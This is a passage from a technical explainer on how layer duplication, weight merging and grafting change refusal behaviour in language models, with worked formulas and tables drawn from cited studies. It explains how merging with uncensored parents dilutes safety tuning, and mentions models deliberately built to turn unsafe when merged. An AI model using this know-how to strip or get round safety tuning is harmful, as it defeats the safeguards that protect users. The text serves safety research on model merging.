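By contrast, ordinary models with duplicated layers do more computation than they were trained to use. The Hacker News user 4bpp thought that repetition helps only by breaking something, and suspected that it breaks a mechanism from post-training that holds reasoning back, perhaps refusal. If the mechanism is refusal, the edited models whose reasoning scores rise should also refuse less.

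Repeating layers can disrupt habits from post-training, as it did with RYS-XLarge's instruction-following and Qwen3.5-9B's thinking tags. But some of the gains that Chen and colleagues and Eyal and colleagues reported were in base models, which have no post-training to disrupt. Maths and logic questions also rarely prompt a refusal, so it isn't clear why weakening refusals would help with them.

The opposite conjecture is that a second pass strengthens refusal. If some layers shift the residual stream towards refusal, running them twice could apply that shift twice. Ouro's harmfulness falls as it runs more loops, especially beyond four, which fits this idea. But this is weak evidence about ordinary models because Ouro, unlike them, was trained to use repeated passes. The evidence from Ouro is also mixed, since attacks on it succeeded more often with more loops in tests by Wang and colleagues.

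Studies of where refusal is stored aren't enough to decide between the two. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when weights were transplanted between models, refusal depended mostly on the MLPs, with layers 8 to 11 especially important. Repeating such layers might well change refusals, but we can't infer the direction of the change from their location. An earlier method for finding "safety layers" assumed that amplifying them, the closest existing parallel to running them twice, makes a model refuse more. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce that method's test of over-refusal, and the method did not pick out the same layers from three different sets of prompts.

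As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of refusal in an ordinary model before and after layer duplication. There is only ChuckMcSneed's informal remark about one self-merge. Ouro-2.6B is technically a layer-duplicated model, because Zhu and colleagues made its 48 layers by copying 24 partway through pretraining. But they then trained it on nearly five trillion more tokens, so its refusals are not evidence of what duplication alone does.

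A small experiment could test this directly. Qwen3-8B is a good candidate because Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating its layers 18 to 22 improves its results on part of MMLU-Pro. Researchers could run the post-trained model and its base version on new reasoning questions, each with and without the repeat. They would also give the post-trained model the 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from the Ouro study, again with and without the repeat. People who don't know which version wrote each reply would sort the replies into refusals, real help and broken text. If the refusal rate is around 85 percent, 260 prompts give a standard error of about three points for the difference between two versions, so the test could detect a change of ten points.

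If 4bpp's conjecture is right, reasoning will improve only in the post-trained model, and that model will refuse less often. If the base model improves just as much, the conjecture fails for this block. If refusals rise only on harmful prompts, the second pass has strengthened the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A rise on both would be over-refusal.

Two controls would help to interpret a fall in refusals. One adds random noise of the same size as the change the second pass makes. If the noise lowers refusals as much as repetition does, refusals are fragile to any disturbance, not just repetition. The other, which 4bpp proposed, deletes the block instead of repeating it. If those layers impair reasoning, deleting them should raise the reasoning score too.

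## Merging checkpoints: averaging weights and what happens to refusal

Weight merging changes only the weights within layers, so each layer still receives its input from the same place in the stack as it did in training. Whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests depends on how much of the parents' safety tuning remains after merging. Unlike layer duplication, merging has been directly tested for its effects on safety several times.

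### Why a shared ancestor matters

A tiny network with one input x and two hidden units shows how averaging unrelated networks can fail when their units are in different orders. Each unit multiplies x by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, then multiplies the result by a second weight. In network A, the first unit has weights 1 and 4, and the second has weights −1 and 2. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order.

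```
network A    y = 4 · max(0, x)   +  2 · max(0, −x)
network B    y = 2 · max(0, −x)  +  4 · max(0, x)
average      y = 3 · max(0, 0·x) +  3 · max(0, 0·x)  =  0
```

Networks A and B both output 4 for x = 1 and 2 for x = −1, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent orderings of the hidden units in a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two layers of ten units have about 13 trillion.

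Fine-tunes of one checkpoint avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reassign the units. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) reports that ordinary instruction fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002.

Small differences also limit how much averaging can hurt. Call the models A and B, their midpoint M and the distance between them d. The loss is the model's average error, g is the slope of the loss at M, and L now stands for the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Then

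```
loss(A)  ≥  loss(M)  +  g · (A − M)  −  (L/2) · (d/2)²
loss(B)  ≥  loss(M)  +  g · (B − M)  −  (L/2) · (d/2)²
```

A and B lie on opposite sides of M, so the slope terms cancel when we average the two lines. This leaves

```
loss(M)  ≤  ½ · loss(A)  +  ½ · loss(B)  +  (L/8) · d²
```

Doubling the distance quadruples the worst possible damage. The formula guarantees that models merge well if they are close enough, but it doesn't show that distant ones merge badly, and L is hard to estimate for a large model. In practice, researchers measure the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the higher of the two models' own losses. Fine-tunes of one checkpoint usually have a low barrier between them. Song and Zheng note that no theory yet explains why the low-loss region around a pretrained model contains fine-tunes for such different tasks.

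A low barrier does not protect refusals, because the formula only requires the merged model's loss to be no worse than the average of its parents' losses. Suppose the loss measures how often a model fails to refuse, and one parent refuses well while the other never does. The midpoint can then fail as often as the two parents do on average and still have a low barrier.

### The merging formulas on a single weight

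Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, and four fine-tunes have changed it as follows:

```
fine-tune A    0.56    task vector  +0.06
fine-tune B    0.54    task vector  +0.04
fine-tune C    0.47    task vector  −0.03
fine-tune D    0.51    task vector  +0.01
```

Linear averaging takes the mean of the four weights. Task arithmetic adds up the four changes, multiplies the sum by a chosen factor λ and adds the result to the base weight:

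```
linear average     (0.56 + 0.54 + 0.47 + 0.51) / 4           =  0.52
task arithmetic    0.50 + λ · (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.01)
                   with λ = 0.4                              =  0.532
```

The two methods give the same result when λ = ¼. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that adding several task vectors can produce one model that performs well on all the tasks.

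Both methods let changes dilute one another. A and B raised this weight substantially, but C's opposite change and D's tiny one pull the average down to a third of A's change. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, propose three steps to prevent this:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20 percent, and setting the rest to zero. Suppose this removes D's +0.01.
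2. Choose a sign by adding up what remains. Here 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.03 = +0.07, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the changes with that sign. A and B give +0.05.

With λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.55. The total size of the changes in each direction determines the sign, not the number of models, so one model with unusually large changes can outweigh several others. If C had changed the weight by −0.12, the sum would have been −0.02, and the merge would have used only C's change.

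DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, drops changes at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate. With a drop rate p, each change τ becomes

```
0              with probability p
τ / (1 − p)    with probability 1 − p
```

At p = 0.9, A's change of +0.06 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and +0.60 otherwise, so on average it is still +0.06. A layer multiplies thousands of such weights by its inputs and adds the results, so most of the random errors cancel. DARE only prepares the changes for another method that combines the models. This is often TIES, and the pair is called DARE-TIES.

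The cancellation works only if the changes are small, even when the models share an ancestor. The random error in each weight has a standard deviation of τ · √(p/(1 − p)), which is three times the original change at p = 0.9 and about ten times at p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When they computed the task vector from Llama 2 and dropped just 10 percent of it, the score on a programming test fell from 63.41 to 0.

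SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the weight vectors A and B, and t runs from 0 to 1, then

```
merged  =  [ sin((1 − t) · Ω) · A  +  sin(t · Ω) · B ]  /  sin Ω
```

For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of about 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc has a length of 1. But models fine-tuned from the same ancestor have weight vectors that point in almost the same direction, so the line and the arc nearly coincide.

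Goddard and colleagues compared these methods by merging Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron-7B, a medical model also derived from Llama 2. The table shows three of their six benchmarks.

| Model | Medical licensing exam | Questions on medical papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.90 | 73.40 | 46.37 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.40 | 71.40 | 33.06 |
| Linear average | 39.10 | 75.60 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 75.60 | 47.97 |
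| TIES | 38.73 | 75.60 | 45.03 |
| DARE-TIES | 36.37 | 72.20 | 41.17 |

The linear average beat both parents on all six benchmarks, while DARE-TIES scored below the better parent on all six. Meditron had been extensively further pretrained on medical text, so its weight changes may have been too large for DARE. None of the benchmarks measures refusal, although only one parent was a safety-tuned chat model.

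A poorly chosen merging method can remove most of one parent model's ability while leaving the other's intact. Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions, with WizardMath-13B. The task arithmetic merge scored 66.34 on grade-school maths, slightly above WizardMath's 64.22. The TIES merge scored only 15.77 but followed instructions slightly better than either WizardLM or the task arithmetic merge, so testing only instruction following would have favoured it.

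### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Merging takes so little compute that hobbyists could make many models, submit them to the Open LLM Leaderboard for scoring, and then merge the best ones again. In January 2024 the top model with 7 billion parameters was supermario_v2, which Yu and colleagues had made by using DARE to merge two models already on the leaderboard. It averaged 75.49 on the leaderboard's six original tests, compared with 75.29 for WestSeverus-7B, the better of those two models.

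That 0.20-point lead could easily be due to chance. The average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, given the number of questions in each test, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered the same questions. The merge also scored lower on two of the six tests, maths and TruthfulQA.

Choosing merges by score is a sound method if the scores come from separate data. Song and Zheng describe the "greedy soup", which starts with one fine-tuned model and adds another to the average only if the result improves on held-out examples. If k models are already in the soup, the next trial is

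```
(k · soup + candidate) / (k + 1)
```

People who selected merges by leaderboard rank did something similar, but they used the leaderboard's test questions instead of held-out examples. Part of each apparent improvement was therefore luck with those particular questions, as in Ng's searches for layers to repeat.

Test-set contamination, which means training a model on the questions later used to test it, makes this selection more harmful. The original leaderboard's questions were public, so they could enter someone's fine-tuning data by accident or on purpose. The memorised answers then become part of that model's task vector, and a merge can inherit them without its maker knowing. The merge file lists the parent models but not their training data.

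How well contamination survives merging depends on how many parents share it. If two descendants of a contaminated fine-tune both still carry its change τ, averaging them gives ½τ + ½τ = τ, the full change. If only one parent carries it, the average keeps half, which may be too little to reproduce the answers. Song and Zheng cite work that deliberately uses merging to make models forget memorised material. On a leaderboard full of related models, though, shared contamination is likely to be common. If contamination adds two points to a score and uncontaminated models differ by a few tenths, people who choose parents from the top of the leaderboard will mostly choose contaminated ones.

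It is hard to infer from the scores how much of this happened. Ng suspected that some leaderboard models had been trained on the test questions. The merge supermario_v2 scored 64.99 on MMLU, barely above the 64.16 that Kim and colleagues list for Mistral 7B, but 71.34 on grade-school maths, compared with Mistral's 37.83. Contamination somewhere in its ancestry could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems. Fresh questions of equal difficulty would distinguish the two, because memorised answers would not help with them.

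### Merging a safe model with an unsafe one

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about refusals in merged models. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed setting the merge weights according to each parent model's estimated safety risk.

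Many of the fine-tunes available to hobbyists as parents are uncensored derivatives, and even one such parent can weaken the effect of safety tuning in the merged model. If safety tuning changed a weight by s, and one parent has kept that change while the other has lost it, an equal average of the two contains only ½s. A parent whose training pushed the weight in the opposite direction would reduce it further.

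Halving a change to the weights does not necessarily halve its effect on refusals. A model refuses when its internal computation makes a refusal more likely than an answer, so a smaller change may alter nothing or may switch most replies from one to the other, and only testing the merged model can show which.

### From instruct model to base model, step by step

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured the effects of gradually blending an instruct model with its own base model to reduce the overconfidence that post-training causes. On one test of graduate-level science, post-training raised the models' average confidence from about 40 to over 90 percent, with no matching gain in accuracy.

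On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the base version of Gemma-3-12B scored 42.35 and the instruct version scored 39.82, but a blend of the two that gave the instruct version a weight of 0.4 scored 44.25. The blend also had a lower calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) than the instruct version, at 0.219 compared with 0.533.

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first, ToxiGen, concerns hateful statements, and higher scores are safer. The second, WMDP, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. The table also includes Gemma's knowledge and instruction-following scores from the paper's SLERP merges.

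| Weight of instruct model | Gemma MMLU-Pro | Gemma IFEval | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

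Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to its base model removed 28.2 of the 43.2 points that post-training had added to its ToxiGen score, while instruction following hardly changed. The same step erased Qwen's entire gain. At a weight of 0.4, where Gemma scored highest on MMLU-Pro, its ToxiGen score was indistinguishable from the base model's. A hobbyist who chose the merge by MMLU-Pro score would have picked that weight.

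Neither test measures refusal, however. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but in the usual version in the software they used, the LM Evaluation Harness, the model judges whether a statement is hateful and is scored on its yes-or-no answer, so the test measures recognition. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at each weight from 0 to 0.3, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to every statement. The drop could therefore reflect a shift towards "yes" or "no" more than a change in how the model treats harmful requests. A sweep of the same ten steps with harmful and harmless prompts would measure refusal with little extra work.

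### Can a merge be less safe than its base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that any blend of an instruct model with its base version is "inherently at least as safe" as the base version. They add that the base model is already public, so the merge brings no new risk.

Their results do not support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3. All nine Gemma merges scored above both parents on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, at 57.2 to 58.8 compared with 56.2 and 56.4. These gaps are small and could be noise. There is also a reason to expect the Gemma gap, because the merges that were better at general knowledge would probably be better at hazardous knowledge too.

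The argument has a deeper problem. A base model may be safe partly because it is bad at following instructions. A merge can regain the ability to give a useful answer before it regains the habit of refusing. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Real help when it does not refuse (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| Instruct | 95 | 90 | 4.5 |
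| Merge | 50 | 80 | 40 |

The merge refuses five times as often as the base model and still gives more harmful help than either parent. The measurements don't show that this happened to Gemma or Qwen, but the possibility is worth testing because ToxiGen scores fell steeply while instruction following stayed nearly intact.

A weaker argument is more convincing, that publishing a merge adds little to what someone determined to misuse a model can do, since that person can already download the base version and fine-tune it. This reasoning does not apply to people who download a merge expecting it to behave like the instruct model. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before use.

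### Merging fine-tunes that share their safety tuning

Merging preserved refusals much better when every parent came from the same chat model. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) used six chat or instruct models, including Llama 2 Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made five versions of each by fine-tuning it on different harmless datasets of general instructions, programming and maths, then merged those versions in all ten possible pairs. They gave the merged models plain harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and used a classifier to judge the replies.

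None of the replies from the Llama 2 merges counted as harmful. The paper lists rates between 0.01 and 0.04 for the Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma merges but gives no unit. Even if these are fractions rather than percentages, at most 4 percent of the replies counted as harmful.

The formula explains why this result is so different from the ToxiGen sweep. Here the task vectors τ start from the chat model, which already contains the safety tuning:

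```
parent A    =  chat + τ_A
parent B    =  chat + τ_B
merged      =  chat + λ · (τ_A + τ_B)
```

The merge keeps the chat model's weights at full strength whatever the value of λ, so it can damage refusals only if the added changes interfere with them. Those changes were small, since they came from one pass through a harmless dataset, and the individual fine-tunes had refused plain requests almost as reliably before merging. Blending an instruct model with its base model, by contrast, shrinks the weight changes made by safety tuning.

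The low rates apply only to plain harmful requests. The merged models withstood attacks, the paper's main subject, far less well. The basic test also had no harmless prompts, so it couldn't detect whether the merged models refused too much, and a classifier that looks only for harmful content would pass gibberish.

### Refusal survives, harm grading does not

Choudhary and colleagues asked whether a merge could keep two safety skills. They made two fine-tunes of the instruct version of Gemma-3-1B. They trained one on about 9,000 examples to grade medical prompts on a four-step scale of harmfulness. They trained the other on about 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts to refuse jailbreak attempts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. The last column of the table is 100 minus the paper's rate of compliance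 with harmless prompts.

| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Jailbreak attempts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

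Refusal survived every merging method although one parent refused almost nothing, so one unsafe parent does not always ruin a merge. The linear average separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the refusal specialist did. It refused fewer of both than the specialist, so the gap between its two refusal rates was similar, at 62.1 points compared with 61.8.

The merges scored below 13 percent on grading, though random guesses among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time. This suggests that they often gave no usable grade, perhaps because they refused. The linear and SLERP results are almost identical because mergekit replaces SLERP with plain averaging when the cosine between the weights is above 0.9995, and the cosine between each layer's weights and the original's was above 0.99987.

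Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the lengths of the task vectors. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and the two were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011) rather than opposed. When they had opposite signs for a weight, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5 percent of the time, which explains why it discarded so much of the grading vector.

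A linear average has no such contest, since it halves both vectors. Geometry can still explain why the shorter one suffers. If the grading vector has length 1 and the refusal vector length 4, at right angles, then

```
original to grading fine-tune                              1
merge to grading fine-tune     ½ · √(1² + 4²)   ≈         2.06
original to refusal fine-tune                              4
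merge to refusal fine-tune     ½ · √(1² + 4²)   ≈         2.06
```

Compared with the original model, the merge is twice as far from one parent, the grading fine-tune, and half as far from the other, the refusal fine-tune.

To test the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which reduced the share of weights that had changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10 to 0.002 percent. Grading stayed at 10.5 percent with linear averaging and 0.4 percent with TIES, though it should have recovered if the size of the weight changes were the only cause. DARE-TIES reached 20.0 percent, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2 percent, close to the original Gemma's. Choudhary and colleagues treat this reversal as support for their explanation, but the DARE-TIES merge had largely lost both skills.

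Grading may be more fragile than refusing. The original Gemma could already refuse some attacks, but it almost never produced a valid grade, so fine-tuning had to teach it that skill from scratch. Half of the grading vector may be too little, whatever is merged with it. A simple control would be to add half of that vector to the original model without the refusal vector. If the resulting model still could not grade prompts, the refusal training would not be the cause.

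The merged Gemma has lost grading, but it may still recognise degrees of harm and have no response left except refusal. Ouro had the opposite fault after one loop, when its internal vectors distinguished harmful from harmless prompts even when it failed to refuse. Choudhary and colleagues found that their merges kept 49 to 65 percent of the attention heads (the parallel units within each attention part) that grading had required, but they did not test whether a classifier could still read the grade from the model's vectors.

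### Parents, weights and the size of task vectors

Together, the experiments show that nobody can predict a merge's refusals from a single number, such as the fraction of safety tuning it retains.

| Merge | Share of the relevant safety training kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two harmless fine-tunes of one chat model | all | at most 4% harmful replies to plain requests |
| Gemma-3-12B instruct at 0.9, base at 0.1 | nine tenths | lost 65% of its ToxiGen gain |
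| Gemma-3-1B refusal and grading fine-tunes, linear average | half | refused 81% of attacks, down from 88% |

The merge that kept half of its refusal training did well, while the one that kept nine tenths of its post-training did badly. Some of this contrast comes from the tests, since ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal, but the sizes of the task vectors probably matter too. A long refusal vector, produced by training on hundreds of thousands of examples, may be larger than refusal requires, so that halving it changes little, while a short one may stop working after a small reduction.

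Knowing the parent models helps predict refusal most in extreme cases. If all of them inherited their safety tuning from one chat model and were lightly fine-tuned on harmless data, the merge will probably still refuse plain requests. If some have lost that tuning, the result depends on the merge weights and on which task vector is larger. Size matters especially in TIES, because the larger change decides the sign. Only testing the finished model can show how such a merge behaves, preferably at several merge weights, because Gemma's ToxiGen score changed more between weights of 0.9 and 1 than over the rest of the range.

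### Merging to restore safety

Averaging weights can also restore lost refusals. Fine-tuning a chat model for a specialised task often weakens its safety tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this loss while still improving performance on the task. If safety tuning had set a weight to 0.50 and the later fine-tuning moved it to 0.54, an equal average sets it to 0.52. The method needs no new safety data, which helps because developers rarely publish their original safety data.

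Hu and colleagues used much the same formula, but their earlier checkpoint was a base model without safety tuning. Moving back towards it lowered the model's safety scores, whereas moving back towards a chat model can raise them.

A specialist that never had safety tuning needs a different source. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) introduces MergeAlign, which combines a specialist's task vector with that of a general instruct model built on the same base:

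```
merged  =  base  +  a · (specialist − base)  +  b · (instruct − base)
```

The method made Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss of specialist skill. A related method, SafeMERGE, merges only the layers where fine-tuning appears to have damaged safety. This should preserve more of the new skill than averaging every layer, provided that SafeMERGE identifies the right ones.

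A higher safety score does not by itself show that a repair worked, since the merged model may just refuse more of everything. In the Gemma-3-1B experiment, the linear merge refused 81 percent of jailbreak attempts, up from 29 percent for the original model, but it also refused 19 percent of harmless prompts, up from 7 percent. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) likewise found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

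People also can't strengthen refusals indefinitely by adding more of the instruct model's task vector. When Hu and colleagues increased the vector's weight from 1.1 to 2, instruction following fell from 75.4 to 10.3 percent and accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 55.1 to 0.6 percent. A model damaged that badly might give little harmful help, but it would also be of little use for anything else.

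Repairs and ordinary merges both need testing after the merge, even if every parent passed its own safety tests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that people can deliberately build models that are safe on their own but become unsafe when merged.

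## Grafting parts of one model into another

Unlike weight merging, grafting takes each part whole from a single model. Hobbyists use grafts to build a mixture of experts out of several fine-tunes, and to let a newer text model process pictures. The best-documented examples don't include refusal tests, but a study from August 2026 moved parts of safety-tuned models into matching models without that tuning and counted the refusals that carried over.

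### A mixture of experts made from four fine-tunes

*Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit*, a Hugging Face article by mlabonne, describes building Beyonder-4x7B-v3 from four fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, specialised in chat, programming, maths and role-play. The chat model supplies the attention and normalisation weights, which all the experts share. Each of the 32 layers contains the MLPs of all four models as experts, and two of them process each token.

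```
shared weights                                  ≈   1.6 billion
one expert       32 MLPs × 176 million          ≈  5.64 billion
stored           1.6 + 4 × 5.64                 ≈  24.2 billion
used per token   1.6 + 2 × 5.64                 ≈  12.9 billion
```

The gate in each layer, also called a router, holds one vector per expert. It takes the dot product of each with the token's vector and picks the two highest scores. Developers of an ordinary mixture of experts train the router together with the experts. Mergekit can set it without training, from a few example prompts for each expert. For the programming expert, mlabonne supplied "code", "python", "javascript", "programming" and "algorithm". Mergekit runs the base model on these words, averages the internal vectors they produce, scales the average to a standard length and stores it as that expert's router vector. With vectors of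 two numbers, a routing decision could look like this:

```
token's vector                (3, 0.5)

programming     (1, 0)        score   3.0
maths           (0.8, 0.6)    score   2.7
role-play       (0, 1)        score   0.5
chat            (−0.6, 0.8)   score  −1.4

F  =  attention output of the chat model
      + 0.57 · MLP output of the programming model
      + 0.43 · MLP output of the maths model
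```

The shares of 0.57 and 0.43 come from applying softmax to the two winning scores.

Mergekit's documentation lists two alternatives. One uses the raw token embeddings of the prompts and the same router for every layer, which needs much less hardware but works "distinctly" worse. The other fills the router with random numbers and suits people who plan to train the model afterwards. A reply in the Hugging Face discussion *How does MergeKit's Moe Integration work?* says that fine-tuning can improve on the prompt method but is "a lot trickier". It also says that all the experts must have the same size and architecture. It presumably helps if the experts share an ancestor too, as it does in frankenmerges. *Symphony-MoE*, by Wang, Peng and Yu, addresses the harder case of experts from different pretrained models.

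mlabonne tested Beyonder on three sets of capability benchmarks. It was the best model of its size and type on EQ-Bench, the emotional-intelligence test, and came close to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a larger mixture of experts that Mistral AI trained as one. mlabonne also warns that such models need more memory and run more slowly, and that with only two experts a plain weight merge may do better. The same comparison would be worth making for four experts, because a weight merge of Beyonder's parents would need less than a third of the memory.

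None of the three benchmarks measures refusal. Routing makes refusal harder to test here, as it does in models that choose a path for each question. Each layer has six possible pairs of experts, so a token can take 6^32 paths, or about 8 × 10^24. The router's prompts describe topics, and the experts may differ in their safety tuning, so testers would need harmful prompts on every topic that the router separates.

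### Moving Llama's vision module to a newer text model

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) introduced two models that accept pictures, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and extra cross-attention layers feed these into the text model. The extra layers take their keys and values from the picture instead of from earlier tokens. In Meta's earlier experiments with this design, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one such layer follows every four layers of the text model, so an 80-layer model gets 20.

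Meta trained the encoder and the cross-attention layers but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters", so that developers could use the result as a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1. That statement covers the main training of the vision parts but not post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, in earlier experiments, Meta also kept the text weights frozen during supervised fine-tuning. In *Llama-3.3-90B-Vision-merged*, the hobbyist gghfez describes the text layers of the released 90B model as identical to those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which anyone with both files could check by comparing the weights.

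Meta had already replaced the text model underneath a vision module in experiments. It first trained the cross-attention layers on top of the base model, then "hot-swap[ped]" the base weights for the instruct model's and continued training the vision parts.

gghfez made a similar swap without the further training. Meta had released Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and gghfez did not expect a vision version of it, so gghfez replaced all the text layers of Llama 3.2 90B Vision with those of Llama 3.3. The only reported result is that the model was "working as expected". gghfez asked whether anyone had a comprehensive vision benchmark, to see whether the new text layers had improved anything.

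This graft's refusals are easier to predict for text prompts than for prompts with pictures. Without a picture, the cross-attention layers don't run, so the model should refuse much as Llama 3.3 does, though its embedding table and output matrix may still be the old ones because gghfez mentions replacing only the layers. With a picture, those 20 cross-attention layers add updates that Meta fitted to the older text model. Meta also used safety data when post-training the vision models. If the text weights stayed frozen throughout, everything the model learned from that data is in the vision parts, and nobody has reported whether it still works with the new text layers.

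Tests of finished vision models suggest that a model's refusals of harmful text are a poor guide to its refusals of harmful pictures. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 472 harmful requests in several forms. In one form, neutral text asked for the steps of the activity shown in a picture, which was either an ordinary image of something harmful or an image of written words. The table shows the percentage of requests that four of the models refused.

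| Model | Harmful text, no picture | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

All ten models refused less often when the harmful content appeared only in an ordinary picture than when it was written as text inside the picture. The refusal mechanism seems to respond mainly to text, including text that the model reads from an image. These models had extensive training with their vision parts in place, so an untrained graft could well do worse.

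The trained connection between picture and text can be very small. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that training about 50 million parameters enabled a frozen 743-billion-parameter text model to score 71.4 percent on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. The adapted models could not compare two pictures, a task their training data had not covered. Similarly, an adapter trained without harmful pictures may add no refusals of its own, although the study's conclusions do not address refusal.

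### Transplanting parts of safety-tuned models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari grafted parts of safety-tuned models on purpose, to find out which parts carry refusal. They used two pairs of models. In each pair, a safety-tuned donor and a recipient without that tuning have the same architecture:

- **Qwen pair.** The donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both with 28 layers. The donor's safety training used about 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreak attempts.
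- **Llama pair.** The donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers.

The two Llama models may be less closely matched than they look. Zong and colleagues describe the donor as a fine-tune of the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, but name the recipient without the word "instruct". If the recipient was the base model, the transplanted parts also carried the effects of the donor's other post-training.

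From each of three collections of harmful prompts, the researchers kept 30 that the donor refused and the recipient answered. Scores therefore range from about 0 for the recipient to about 30 for the donor, and a transplant's score shows how much of that difference it transfers. The scores do not measure how often a model refuses harmful prompts in general. The researchers read every reply and counted only explicit refusals that recognised the harm, so gibberish did not count as a refusal.

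The table shows the number of refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order. The last column comes from a later check of only the Qwen pair, using 100 new prompts selected the same way.

| Part taken from the donor | Qwen pair | Llama pair | Qwen pair, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
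| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 | 44 |
| Attention weights of all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 |
| MLP weights of all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 | 61 |

Grafting five layers transferred few refusals in the Qwen pair and almost none in the Llama pair. Grafting half the layers transferred many more, but the half that transferred more was the second in the Qwen pair and the first in the Llama pair. The two Llama halves contain the same number of weights, yet on TwinPrompt one transferred 18 refusals and the other none.

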